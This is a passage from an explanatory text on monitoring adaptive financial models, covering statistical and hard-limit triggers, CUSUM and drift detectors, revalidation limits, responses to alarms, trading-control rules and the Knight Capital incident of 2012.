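A trigger is easy to ignore if any part of it is missing. If nobody has fixed the reference window, a manager can compare one bad week with another and find no change. The deadline matters more for an adaptive model than for a fixed one, because a model that updates daily will be seven versions past the one that caused the alarm after a week's delay. The trigger also needs an owner. Naveed and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if the firm has assigned responsibilities and escalation procedures, however accurate the detection.

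### Statistical triggers, hard limits and events

The release-rate trigger is statistical because it compares behaviour with what is normal. A hard limit is a boundary that doesn't depend on what is normal, such as a maximum daily loss, a maximum exposure to one borrower, a cap on orders per minute or a list of permitted actions.

A statistical trigger and a hard limit can be set at very different levels. Suppose a trading model's daily result has a standard deviation of £200,000. A statistical trigger at three standard deviations would react to a loss of £600,000, but the firm may have decided that it can't afford to lose more than £400,000 in a day. The hard limit has to come from the firm's risk appetite, not from past data. Hard limits also work from the first day, and software can enforce them immediately, but they react late. If the issuer's only trigger were a blocking rate of 2%,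 the rate could rise from 1.0% to 1.9% without setting it off.

An event trigger fires when someone makes a change such as launching a product, adding a data source or installing a vendor's new version. It can fire before the change has produced any data. When the issuer launches a card for teenagers, nightly retraining may soon make the scores look sensible, so statistical triggers may never fire. A rule requiring validators to test the model on a product's intended customers before launch would catch the problem. However, event triggers depend on somebody reporting the event, and a vendor may update a model without telling its clients unless the contract requires notice.

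In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a non-binding framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document which actions a system can take and which circumstances call for human review or suspension, and may reassess the system after any material change. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Statistical triggers work well for average performance, but rare events usually need hard limits because there are too few of them to establish what is normal.

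### False alarms and delay

Suppose a bank runs 200 models, tracks 20 measures for each and checks every measure daily. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the bank should expect

$$200 \times 20 \times 0.01 = 40$$

false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, they would occupy nearly two people full time. If real problems set off another two alarms a day, 95% of all alarms would still be false. The average of 40 holds even if the measures are related, but related measures tend to fire together, so the bank might have several quiet days and then 200 alarms at once.

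To get one false alarm a day, the bank has to cut the false alarm rate to one in 4,000 checks. For a measure that follows a normal distribution, this means moving the threshold from 2.58 to 3.66 standard deviations either side of the average. The bank then takes longer to detect real faults. If a fault shifts the measure by two standard deviations and keeps it there, the measure crosses the lower threshold on 28% of days, so the bank waits 3.5 days on average for an alarm. It crosses the higher threshold on only 5% of days, and the average wait is 21 days.

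A persistence rule can give both fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than the higher threshold. If the bank keeps the 1% threshold but requires crossings on two consecutive days, false alarms fall to about 0.4 a day and the same fault takes about 16 days to detect. These figures assume that days are independent, which is rarely true. A public holiday or a large promotion can distort a measure for a week, and then the second crossing adds little evidence.

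The bank can set different thresholds for different models. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests basing thresholds and escalation on a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. If the bank kept the 1% rate for its ten most consequential models and used one in 4,000 for the rest, it would get about three false alarms a day, two of them from those ten models.

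### Adding up small signals

A threshold on a single day's figure discards the evidence from the days before it. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds that evidence up. Let $x_t$ be how far the measure on day $t$ is above its reference average, in standard deviations. Then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

starting from $S_0 = 0$, with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, explains the two adjustments to a plain running total. Subtracting the allowance $k$ pulls the sum down when nothing has changed, and resetting it to zero stops old good days from cancelling out new bad ones. The best value of $k$ is half the shift the firm wants to detect.

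With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, nine days might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

No single day is even two standard deviations above average, but the sum passes 4 on day 9. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so the best guess is that the shift began on day 4. An investigator can use that estimate to decide which night's update to look at first.

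After a sustained shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by an average of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ a day, so the delay before it reaches 4 is about $4/0.5 = 8$ days. The exact average, called the average run length, is 8.38 days, according to tables from SAS, a statistics software company. The table below gives average run lengths for a pair of CUSUMs that detect rises and falls, from the SAS tables, and for a simple limit of three standard deviations, from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

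| Sustained shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, $h = 4$ | CUSUM, $h = 5$ | Simple limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 168 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 155 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A CUSUM that detects only rises, with $h = 4$, gives a false alarm every 335 periods. The simple limit is faster than the CUSUM only for very large shifts, so firms often run both. Other ways of combining days do about as well. In the same chapter's figures, a moving average that weights recent days more heavily detects a one-standard-deviation shift in 10.4 periods and gives a false alarm every 465, the same as the CUSUM with $h = 5$.

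Raising $h$ by 1 multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two days to the time needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift. This makes CUSUM well suited to a bank with thousands of measures. According to an approximation that Bourazas gives, the bank with 4,000 daily checks could set $h \approx 7.1$ to get one false alarm a day, and would detect a one-standard-deviation shift in about 15 days. A threshold on single days with the same false-alarm rate would take more than 250 days to detect the shift.

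These figures assume that each day's value is independent of the last, and they get much worse when it isn't. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values cuts the time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. The issuer should expect strong correlation, because consecutive nightly versions share almost 99% of their training data. The usual remedy is to predict each day's value from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. The issuer could also try different values of $h$ on a past period when nothing was wrong and count the alarms.

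After fixing a fault, staff can restart the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero so that an alarm comes sooner if the fix didn't work. With $h = 5$, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 periods to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 periods to 430.

### Detectors that watch each prediction

CUSUM works on daily figures. Computer scientists have developed other detectors for streams of individual predictions, mostly to tell software when to retrain. One of the best known is the drift detection method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, based on a model's error rate. After $i$ cases, the rate is $p_i$ and its standard deviation is

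$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

The software stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and declares drift at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. If the error rate falls back before then, it treats the warning as a false alarm. Once it declares drift, it trains a new model on the cases since the warning. A firm that wants people involved could instead notify the owner at the warning level and require a decision at the drift level.

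The method's guarantee against false alarms is weak. Gama and colleagues link the two levels to 95% and 99% confidence, but those figures rely on a normal approximation for a single check, and the software checks after every case. They found no false alarms on a census dataset that should have contained no drift, which is encouraging but is only one test. The method also takes longer to detect drift the more cases it has seen, because $p_i$ averages over every case since the start. If a model's error rate doubles from 5% to 10% after 10,000 cases, the method needs about 960 more cases to declare drift, compared with about 8,800 if the change comes after a million.

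Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, avoids this by dropping old data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast their data change. The software keeps a window $W$ of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older part with $n_0$ cases and a newer part with $n_1$. It drops the older part if the two average error rates differ by more than

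$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of cases in the window and $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With more cases on both sides, the software can detect smaller differences. The threshold rises slightly with $|W|$ because a longer window offers more places to split it, and so more chances of a false alarm.

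Unlike the drift detection method, Bifet and Gavaldà's method has proven limits on how often it raises false alarms or misses changes. But even a low error rate per check adds up over thousands of checks. The proof also covers only whether the average has changed, not why, so it doesn't prevent mistakes like the one with the youngest mortgages.

The main complaint about such detectors is false alarms. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) write that current ones miss few changes but still tend to raise too many alarms. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, tested 15 detectors on artificial and real data and found that good results on one did not carry over to the other. Among those that monitor errors the way a factory monitors defects, the detector that did best on sudden changes in artificial data did worst on real data. All their datasets had equal numbers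 of both outcomes, whereas fraud is rare.

A detector based on errors also needs outcomes. The issuer's outcomes are disputes that arrive 30 days late, so the issuer can't rely on such a detector to intervene quickly.

### A limit on ever raising a false alarm

Conformal test martingales offer a much stronger guarantee. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, proposed them for deciding when a model needs retraining. The software gives each case a score $\alpha$, such as the actual outcome minus the prediction, and works out where the newest score ranks among all scores so far:

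$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i < \alpha_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n}$$

The symbol # means the number of cases, and $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 used to break ties. If nothing has changed, the newest case is equally likely to rank anywhere, so $p_n$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

A gambler who starts with £1 could bet that the ranks are not evenly spread. Betting on high ranks multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + (p_n - 0.5)$ at each case. If the ranks really are even, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching £$c$ is at most $1/c$. An alarm set at £100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding while the ranks stay even, however long the monitoring lasts. By comparison, a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The alarm can still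 sound quickly after a real change. If every new case ranked at 0.9, each would multiply the money by 1.4, and 14 cases would take it from £1 to more than £100.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to rate white wines and then switching to red ones. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay ranged from 55 wines for a neural network to 156 for a support vector model. Scoring each wine by its distance from the nearest one in the training data cut the delay to 29 wines. That version works without outcome data, but it also reacts to changes that don't make the predictions worse.

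The guarantee delays the alarm after a real change, because the gambler slowly loses money while nothing changes and the bets have to win it back before the alarm can sound. Vovk and colleagues address this by comparing the gambler's fortune now with its value at every earlier point, as if a new gambler had started each day. This method no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and guarantees only a minimum average time before one.

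Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no method can have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a small chance of ever raising one. They proved that the delay of the standard version can grow in proportion to the time before the change, so a change in a model that has run normally for two years may take twice as long to detect as a change after one year. Their version starts a new gambler at every case and limits the false-alarm probability by giving each successive gambler a smaller share of a fixed total. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and in one simulation it detected a late change about 350 times faster. They also warn that a method with a long average time between false alarms can still have a substantial chance of an early one.

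The 1% limit covers only alarms that arise by chance. It assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, but Saturday's payments always differ from Friday's, so the gambler could win by betting on the day of the week. The issuer would then get an alarm that is correct but useless. Nightly retraining also produces different versions of the model, whose scores aren't comparable, so the issuer would have to score every payment with one fixed version, such as the approved one.

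### Limits on cumulative change

All of these detectors look for evidence that something has changed. The issuer already knows that its model changes every night, and needs to know when the changes have added up to something its validators never examined. The simplest way is to compare each new version with two earlier ones, yesterday's and the last validated one, on the same payments. If $b_t$ is the new version's blocking rate, $b_{t-1}$ yesterday's and $b_v$ the last validated version's, the issuer might require

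$$|b_t - b_{t-1}| \le 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad |b_t - b_v| \le 0.2$$

in percentage points. Failing the first condition stops one update. Failing the second requires revalidation.

Under the nightly test alone, a steady rise of 0.01 points a night took the blocking rate from 1.0% to 1.9% in 90 nights. With the second condition, the issuer has to revalidate on night 21, when the rate is 1.21%. If the rate rose by the full 0.05 points allowed each night, the issuer would have to revalidate on night 5. Random changes of 0.01 points a night would rarely trigger revalidation, because they would typically take about 400 nights to reach the second condition's limit, even in a model that learns continuously and lets them accumulate.

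CUSUM is a poor substitute here if the issuer runs it on the nightly changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.02 points and $k = 0.5$, the sum subtracts 0.01 points every night, which cancels out the steady rise of the same size. Running CUSUM on the gap between the live and validated versions works much better, because that gap keeps growing.

The blocking rate can stay the same while the model's decisions change. Suppose the new and validated versions each block 10,000 of the same million payments, but have only 6,000 blocked payments in common. They then disagree on 8,000 payments despite having the same blocking rate. The issuer should therefore also set a limit on the share of decisions on which the versions differ. Two versions trained on almost the same data will disagree a little, so the issuer should measure that normal disagreement before choosing the limit.

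Put together, the issuer's triggers might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Condition | Threshold | Who acts, and when | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rate differs from yesterday's version | 0.05 points | Software, before the new version goes live | Keep yesterday's version |
| Blocking rate differs from the last validated version | 0.2 points | Head of validation, within five working days | Stop updates and revalidate |
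| Decisions differ from the last validated version | 0.5% of payments | Head of validation, within five working days | Stop updates and revalidate |
| Actual blocking rate in any hour | 3% | Duty fraud manager, within 15 minutes | Switch to the fallback model |
| New product, data source or use | Any | Product owner, before launch | Validate for the new use |

Updates have to stop while validators work, because the model could otherwise move another 0.35 points in a week without failing the nightly test. The limit on the actual blocking rate is necessary because the version comparisons deliberately leave out changes in customers' behaviour, and a failed payment affects the customer in the same way whichever kind of drift caused it.

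Each revalidation makes the new version the reference, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Five revalidations in a year, each after a rise of 0.2 percentage points, would take the blocking rate from 1.0% to 2.0%, with a validator approving every step. The issuer can prevent this with another limit that stays tied to the original approval, such as a blocking rate of 1.5% that only the committee responsible for risk appetite may raise.

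In the Bank of England slides, the PRA says its model-risk principles call for new development tests when changes to a dynamic model add up to a material change, as well as after any single material change. The PRA leaves firms to decide how much cumulative change is material.

### Thresholds that firms and researchers have proposed

Firms rarely publish their thresholds. One of the more specific proposals comes from Xu and colleagues. For their cheque-fraud system, they suggest an alert when either of two things happens:

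- The 30-day average of PR-AUC falls more than 5% below its baseline. PR-AUC summarises, over all possible cut-offs, the trade-off between precision (the share of alerts that are really fraud) and recall (the share of frauds the model catches).
- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on an important input gives a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a shift less than 1% of the time.

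Neither condition triggers retraining until the relevant stakeholders approve it. The software would then retrain the model on 12 months of labelled data and test it on held-out data. Xu and colleagues proposed this monitoring but had not deployed it, because automated retraining needs real data with confirmed frauds and their data were synthetic. Nobody knows yet how often the alerts would fire or whether they would be accurate.

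The 5% threshold would probably be noisy, because the synthetic dataset contained only 438 fraudulent clients over 12 months, or about 36 a month. A model that catches 94% of them finds 34, and missing two more would cut its recall by 6%. PR-AUC doesn't move exactly in step with recall, but with so few frauds a month it would probably fall by 5% fairly often by chance. Outcomes also arrive late, because a foreign cheque can take up to 30 days to clear. The input test is also easy to set off. If the bank tested 20 independent inputs at the 1% level, each round would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

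The proposal also doesn't specify the trigger's baseline period, who the stakeholders are or how quickly they must decide. If the baseline moved after each retraining, the alert would have the same weakness as SHERLOCK's 5% trigger.

### Setting thresholds from the cost of errors

SAS describes how a firm can choose a CUSUM's settings to achieve particular average run lengths, particular error probabilities, or the lowest cost. Aiming for the lowest cost is the most useful of the three for a firm that can roughly estimate what its mistakes cost.

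Suppose investigating a false alarm costs the issuer £2,000 in staff time. Once a year, on average, a fault raises a daily measure by one standard deviation and costs £500 a day until someone detects it. The run lengths for a CUSUM that watches for rises, with $k = 0.5$, then give these yearly costs:

| $h$ | False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms | Days to detect | Loss before detection | Total |
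|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | £6,200 | 6.4 | £3,200 | £9,400 |
| 4 | 1.1 | £2,200 | 8.4 | £4,200 | £6,400 |
| 5 | 0.4 | £800 | 10.4 | £5,200 | £6,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | £300 | 12.4 | £6,200 | £6,500 |

The cheapest choice is $h = 5$, but 4 and 6 cost only slightly more, so the issuer doesn't need precise cost estimates. If the fault cost £5,000 a day, $h = 3$ would be the cheapest of the four, and the issuer should accept three false alarms a year. The main argument against giving every model the same threshold is that the cheapest threshold depends on how much a fault costs.

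The calculation leaves out some important harms. An honest customer whose payment fails at a petrol station is harmed in a way that doesn't appear in the issuer's accounts, so a threshold based on the issuer's losses will be too loose unless it includes a value for that harm. False alarms may also do more harm than taking up staff time, if staff who see many of them start to dismiss real ones. An average is also the wrong basis for limiting losses that could ruin the firm. A trading firm shouldn't accept a small yearly chance of bankruptcy because investigating alarms is expensive, so its hard limit on losses has to come from its risk appetite.

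### Who may loosen a threshold

The people who receive the alarms have the most reason to want fewer of them. For example, a fraud manager with a target for quick decisions will find good arguments for raising a threshold after a bad week, and some will be right. It is sensible to let the trigger's owner tighten it without approval but require independent approval, usually from validation or risk management, to loosen it. Only the board or committee that sets the firm's risk appetite should be able to change a hard limit based on it.

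Before approving a looser threshold, the reviewer can apply it to the past year's data and list the alarms that would not have gone off. If all of them were false, the case for loosening is strong. If one exposed a broken data feed, the owner has to explain how the firm would otherwise have found the fault. Temporary exceptions, such as a higher limit for December, need an expiry date. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework lists control exceptions among the things a bank may report internally. Such reports would let senior managers see when one team repeatedly asks for looser limits.

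A firm can also loosen a trigger without changing the threshold, by moving the reference window to a more recent period, requiring three crossings instead of two, or extending a deadline. These changes therefore need the same approval as a change to the threshold.

Monitoring software can also loosen a trigger when the model is adaptive. Many monitoring systems set the limit at three standard deviations from the average, using the last 30 days' figures. Suppose the standard deviation of the issuer's daily blocking rate is normally 0.05 points, which puts the limit 0.15 points from the average. If nightly updates make the model more erratic and the standard deviation doubles, the limit widens to 0.30 points. The trigger is then less sensitive when the model is less stable, and nobody has approved the change. The issuer can prevent this by calculating the standard deviation once, from the period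 before approval, and changing it only when the model is revalidated.

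## What happens after a trigger fires

When a trigger fires, its owner knows the deadline but usually not the cause, so the first response often has to limit the harm from a fault nobody has identified yet.

Supervisors mostly let firms choose how to respond. Under the PRA's draft principles, *Model risk management principle for banks* (2022), firms were to restrict a model's use after a breach, and could turn to alternative models, closer review, recalibration or redevelopment. In the final version, the PRA's *Overview of the principles* calls more generally for established procedures for dealing with models that under-perform. The 2026 US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions redevelopment, recalibration and overlays, which are manual corrections to a model's output.

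### Responses in order of severity

The card issuer might divide up the decisions like this:

| Response | Who decides | Speed | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Owner of the trigger | Hours or days | Any harm continues meanwhile | The owner explains the alarm away |
| Add human review | Owner and head of the review team | Hours | Staff time and delays | Cases arrive faster than staff can review them |
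| Tighten limits | Owner, with independent review | Minutes | Some good business refused | The change hides the fault |
| Freeze learning | Owner or software | Before the next update | The model slowly becomes outdated | The live version is already faulty |
| Return to an earlier version | Owner and head of validation | Minutes, if stored | Recent learning lost | The old version no longer fits the data or software |
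| Switch to the fallback model | Duty manager, with advance approval | Minutes | More fraud missed | The fallback has the same fault |
| Stop the system | Named senior manager or software | Seconds | Loss of the service | Nothing replaces it |

Human reviewers make mistakes, and how much they can help also depends on how long a decision can wait. Xu and colleagues report that fraud staff can spend up to 20 minutes on one cheque alert, so one person might clear 24 in an eight-hour day. That is workable for cheque deposits because the client can't withdraw the money until the next business day. The card issuer's analysts, by contrast, can review payments only after the model has blocked or allowed them.

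Tightening limits can mean capping the size of loans a model may approve, or moving the score cut-off. Suppose the issuer's blocking rate has risen to 1.9%, and the fraud manager raises the cut-off until the rate returns to 1.0%. The alarm stops, but if the model now ranks payments badly, it may still be blocking the wrong ones. The PRA's principles call for independent review of such adjustments. An adjustment also needs an expiry date. Otherwise it may stay in force after someone has fixed the model, and the issuer would then be correcting for the same fault twice.

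Freezing learning ranks fourth in severity, but it should often be the first response for a model that retrains every night. Skipping one update does very little harm because consecutive versions share nearly all their training data, while running it could train the model on another night's bad data.

A rollback returns the model to an earlier version. It works well after a sudden fault, if the issuer still has the version from the night before. It is less useful after a slow drift. If the blocking rate has risen by 0.01 points a night for 90 nights, going back a week only lowers it from 1.9% to 1.83%. The issuer would have to return to the last validated version and lose three months of learning about new fraud. The issuer also has to freeze updates before a rollback, or the restored version will retrain that night on the data that caused the trouble.

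A fallback model is a simpler or earlier model that the firm has approved in advance to take over. In its slides, the Bank of England supports advance approval because a machine-learning model may deteriorate so abruptly that there is little time to fix it. It recommends kill switches, which stop a system at once, only "in extremis".

### Finding the cause before retraining

The team then has to work out whether the data are wrong, the world has changed, or an update has made the model worse. Retraining is sensible if the world has changed, but if the data are wrong, it can make the fault much more harmful.

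Suppose the feed that supplies the age of each customer's account breaks for a quarter of the issuer's established customers, and software fills the gaps with zeros. New accounts normally make 40,000 of the million payments a day, but now another 240,000 appear to come from new accounts. Suppose also that 1% of payments from new accounts are fraudulent, compared with 0.22% from older accounts. The model treats new accounts as risky, so it starts to block honest customers who have held their cards for years.

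After three days, the stored data contain 720,000 payments with a false account age. In a 90-day training window, they join 3.6 million payments from accounts that really are new, and the apparent fraud rate for new accounts falls from 1% to 0.87%. If the manager decides that the model needs to adapt faster and shortens the window to seven days, only 280,000 genuine payments remain, and the apparent rate falls to

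$$\frac{280{,}000 \times 1\% + 720{,}000 \times 0.22\%}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.44\%$$

The retrained model blocks fewer of these payments, so complaints fall and the alarm stops. The manager will probably conclude that retraining worked. But once engineers repair the feed, the model will underestimate the risk of genuinely new accounts by more than half.

Comparing versions on current and stored payments can help to separate the causes:

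| Test | Data fault | Changed world | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the approved version on today's payments | Abnormal | Often abnormal | Normal |
| Run the live version on stored payments from before the alarm | Normal | Normal | Abnormal |
| Compare today's inputs with the source records | They differ | They match | They match |

These patterns are clear only if investigators act before the model has retrained many times. A model that has learned from bad data looks like a faulty update, even after engineers have repaired the feed. To check for this, investigators can repeat the training without the data from the suspect days and see whether the fault disappears. The live version may also treat old payments differently because it has correctly learned about a new kind of fraud. Concept drift may leave the approved version's blocking rate normal, and investigators can then detect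 it only from confirmed frauds.

The timing often helps distinguish a data fault from a change in customer behaviour. A data fault tends to start at a particular minute and affect one field or one supplier, whereas customers rarely all change their habits at once. Phoning customers is slower but gives more direct evidence. If 95 of 100 newly blocked customers confirm that they made the payment, the model is wrong about those 95, whatever the cause.

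### Testing a replacement

Once the team has a corrected version, it must test whether that version is better than the one in use. Replaying stored payments is the quickest way to do this, but it can't show whether the new version works with live data feeds or responds fast enough.

In shadow testing, the new version scores live payments while the old one continues to make every decision. The issuer should run the test for at least a week so that it covers a weekend. Shadow testing puts no customers at risk, but it can't show how customers or thieves would respond to the new version's decisions.

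The most informative payments are those on which the two versions disagree. Suppose that on one day each blocks 2,000 payments that the other would allow. Staff phone 200 customers from each group and find that 30% of the payments blocked only by the new version were frauds, compared with 20% of those blocked only by the old one. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

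so a gap of 10 points is fairly good evidence that the new version is better. The issuer gets this answer in a few days, without waiting for disputes. The same method works for a challenger model that the issuer keeps running beside the live one.

Next, the issuer can release the new version to a random 1% of cards. It should assign whole cards rather than single payments, so that a customer doesn't get different treatment from one purchase to the next. These cards make about 10,000 payments a day, and the new version should block 100 of them, give or take 10. If it blocked twice as many as intended, the issuer would notice within a day.

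A small release takes much longer to show whether the new version misses more fraud. If the old version misses 500 frauds a day across all cards, it would miss about five in a 1% sample. A new version that misses six is 20% worse, but the issuer would need about 24 days of payments for the excess to reach twice its standard deviation, and then another 30 days for the disputes to arrive. Releasing it to 10% of cards cuts the 24 days to between two and three, but exposes ten times as many customers to the new version and doesn't shorten the wait for disputes.

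A model that retrains every night would have gone through more than 50 versions before the smaller test ended. The issuer can therefore use a test this long to evaluate only its retraining method, and has to rely on limits and quick comparisons to catch a bad version.

To roll back to an old version, the issuer needs the model file, its cut-off, the code that prepares its inputs, and the inputs themselves, which a supplier may since have changed or withdrawn. To find out why a version went wrong, the team also needs the data it was trained on. The issuer can limit how much it has to store by keeping each day's payments once and recording later corrections separately.

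Xu and colleagues had proposed but not yet deployed a central register for their cheque-fraud system. It would record each model version's training date, settings, performance and status (shadow, production or retired). Every prediction would carry the version number, so staff could trace a bad decision to the version that made it.

### Why trading needs automatic responses

A card issuer has minutes to switch models, but a trading system can send thousands of orders before anyone reads an alert. Trading firms therefore let software respond first, and people then decide what to do next.

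The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to check every order before it reaches the market. Software must block orders whose price is outside a set range or whose value or volume is unusually large, and must cap the number of messages the firm sends. Firms must also count how many times an algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a set number of repeats, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

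In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority published a briefing on how national supervisors should apply these rules (ESMA, 2026). It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. Changing a hard block requires a thorough review involving the risk and compliance departments. Splitting a blocked order into smaller ones to get under the limit is not allowed.

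When an algorithm splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, each child order could be within the limits while the total grows indefinitely. ESMA expects firms to also compare the running total with the parent order, which would stop an algorithm stuck in a loop.

Real-time monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the trading, and ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent. The firm can respond narrowly, for example by withdrawing an algorithm from one share or one market, or it can use its "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To cancel orders selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

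The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is less detailed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted it in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule sets no time limit for alerts and doesn't explicitly require a kill function.

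Such controls suit adaptive models because they don't depend on what a model has learned. A limit of $1 million per order applies equally to a fixed algorithm and to one that changed an hour ago. But these controls catch only extreme behaviour. A model that has learned to trade at slightly bad prices can lose money all day without breaking an order limit, so the firm also needs a limit on total loss.

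ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, to update the limits during the day as market conditions change. Software could then loosen a limit just as a model becomes erratic, as with the card issuer's triggers, so a cautious firm would require a person to approve any loosening.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented example of a failed response is Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The facts come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

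Knight used a system called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller "child orders" and send them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the system's eight servers so that customers could use a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to orders, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier but had never deleted it.

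| Date or time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician fails to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checks |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Emails begin to arrive with the error "Power Peg disabled"; staff receive 97 before the market opens |
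| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| During the incident | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse |
| After about 45 minutes | Knight stops sending the orders |

The eighth server still had Power Peg, so the flag activated the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders after it had filled the original orders. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and having sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

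Knight had not designed the 97 emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read messages of that kind. The emails had no threshold, owner, deadline or required action.

The account where the unwanted trades accumulated also had a hard limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The screen that staff used to watch positions didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. If the positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. After five seconds, when an alert might have gone out, they would have been at about $12 million. If someone had then taken two minutes to disconnect SMARS, they would have reached about $300 million. Only an automatic block could have kept them near $2 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies,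 but not for SMARS.

The rollback made things worse because staff wrongly blamed the new code. When they removed it from the seven servers running it, the same flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the system continued to trade. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

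Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the market access rule.

SMARS was a fixed program and its failure was a deployment error, so the case provides no evidence that adaptive models drift or fail more often than other software. It does show how quickly an automated system can do damage when its limits aren't connected to it, and how a rollback can fail. Rolling back could well be harder for a firm with hundreds of stored versions.

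Knight's failure was also easy to recognise, because its system turned 212 orders into millions. An adaptive trading model that had learned something harmful might send a normal number of orders at plausible prices, which a check for duplicated orders would not catch.

### Why stopping is risky too

Disconnecting SMARS ended the unwanted orders but left Knight with billions of dollars of shares. A kill function likewise cancels orders that have not yet traded but leaves existing positions in place. Suppose an algorithm has bought £100 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone stops it before it sells the futures, a 2% fall costs the firm £2 million. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have other ways of managing the positions it leaves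 behind.

If the card issuer stops its fraud model, it has to either refuse every payment or let every payment through unscreened. The model normally stops 2,000 frauds a day and misses 500. At £200 per fraud, letting every payment through would raise daily losses from £100,000 to £500,000, and further once thieves noticed. A fallback model that caught 60% of frauds would limit the losses to £200,000 a day.

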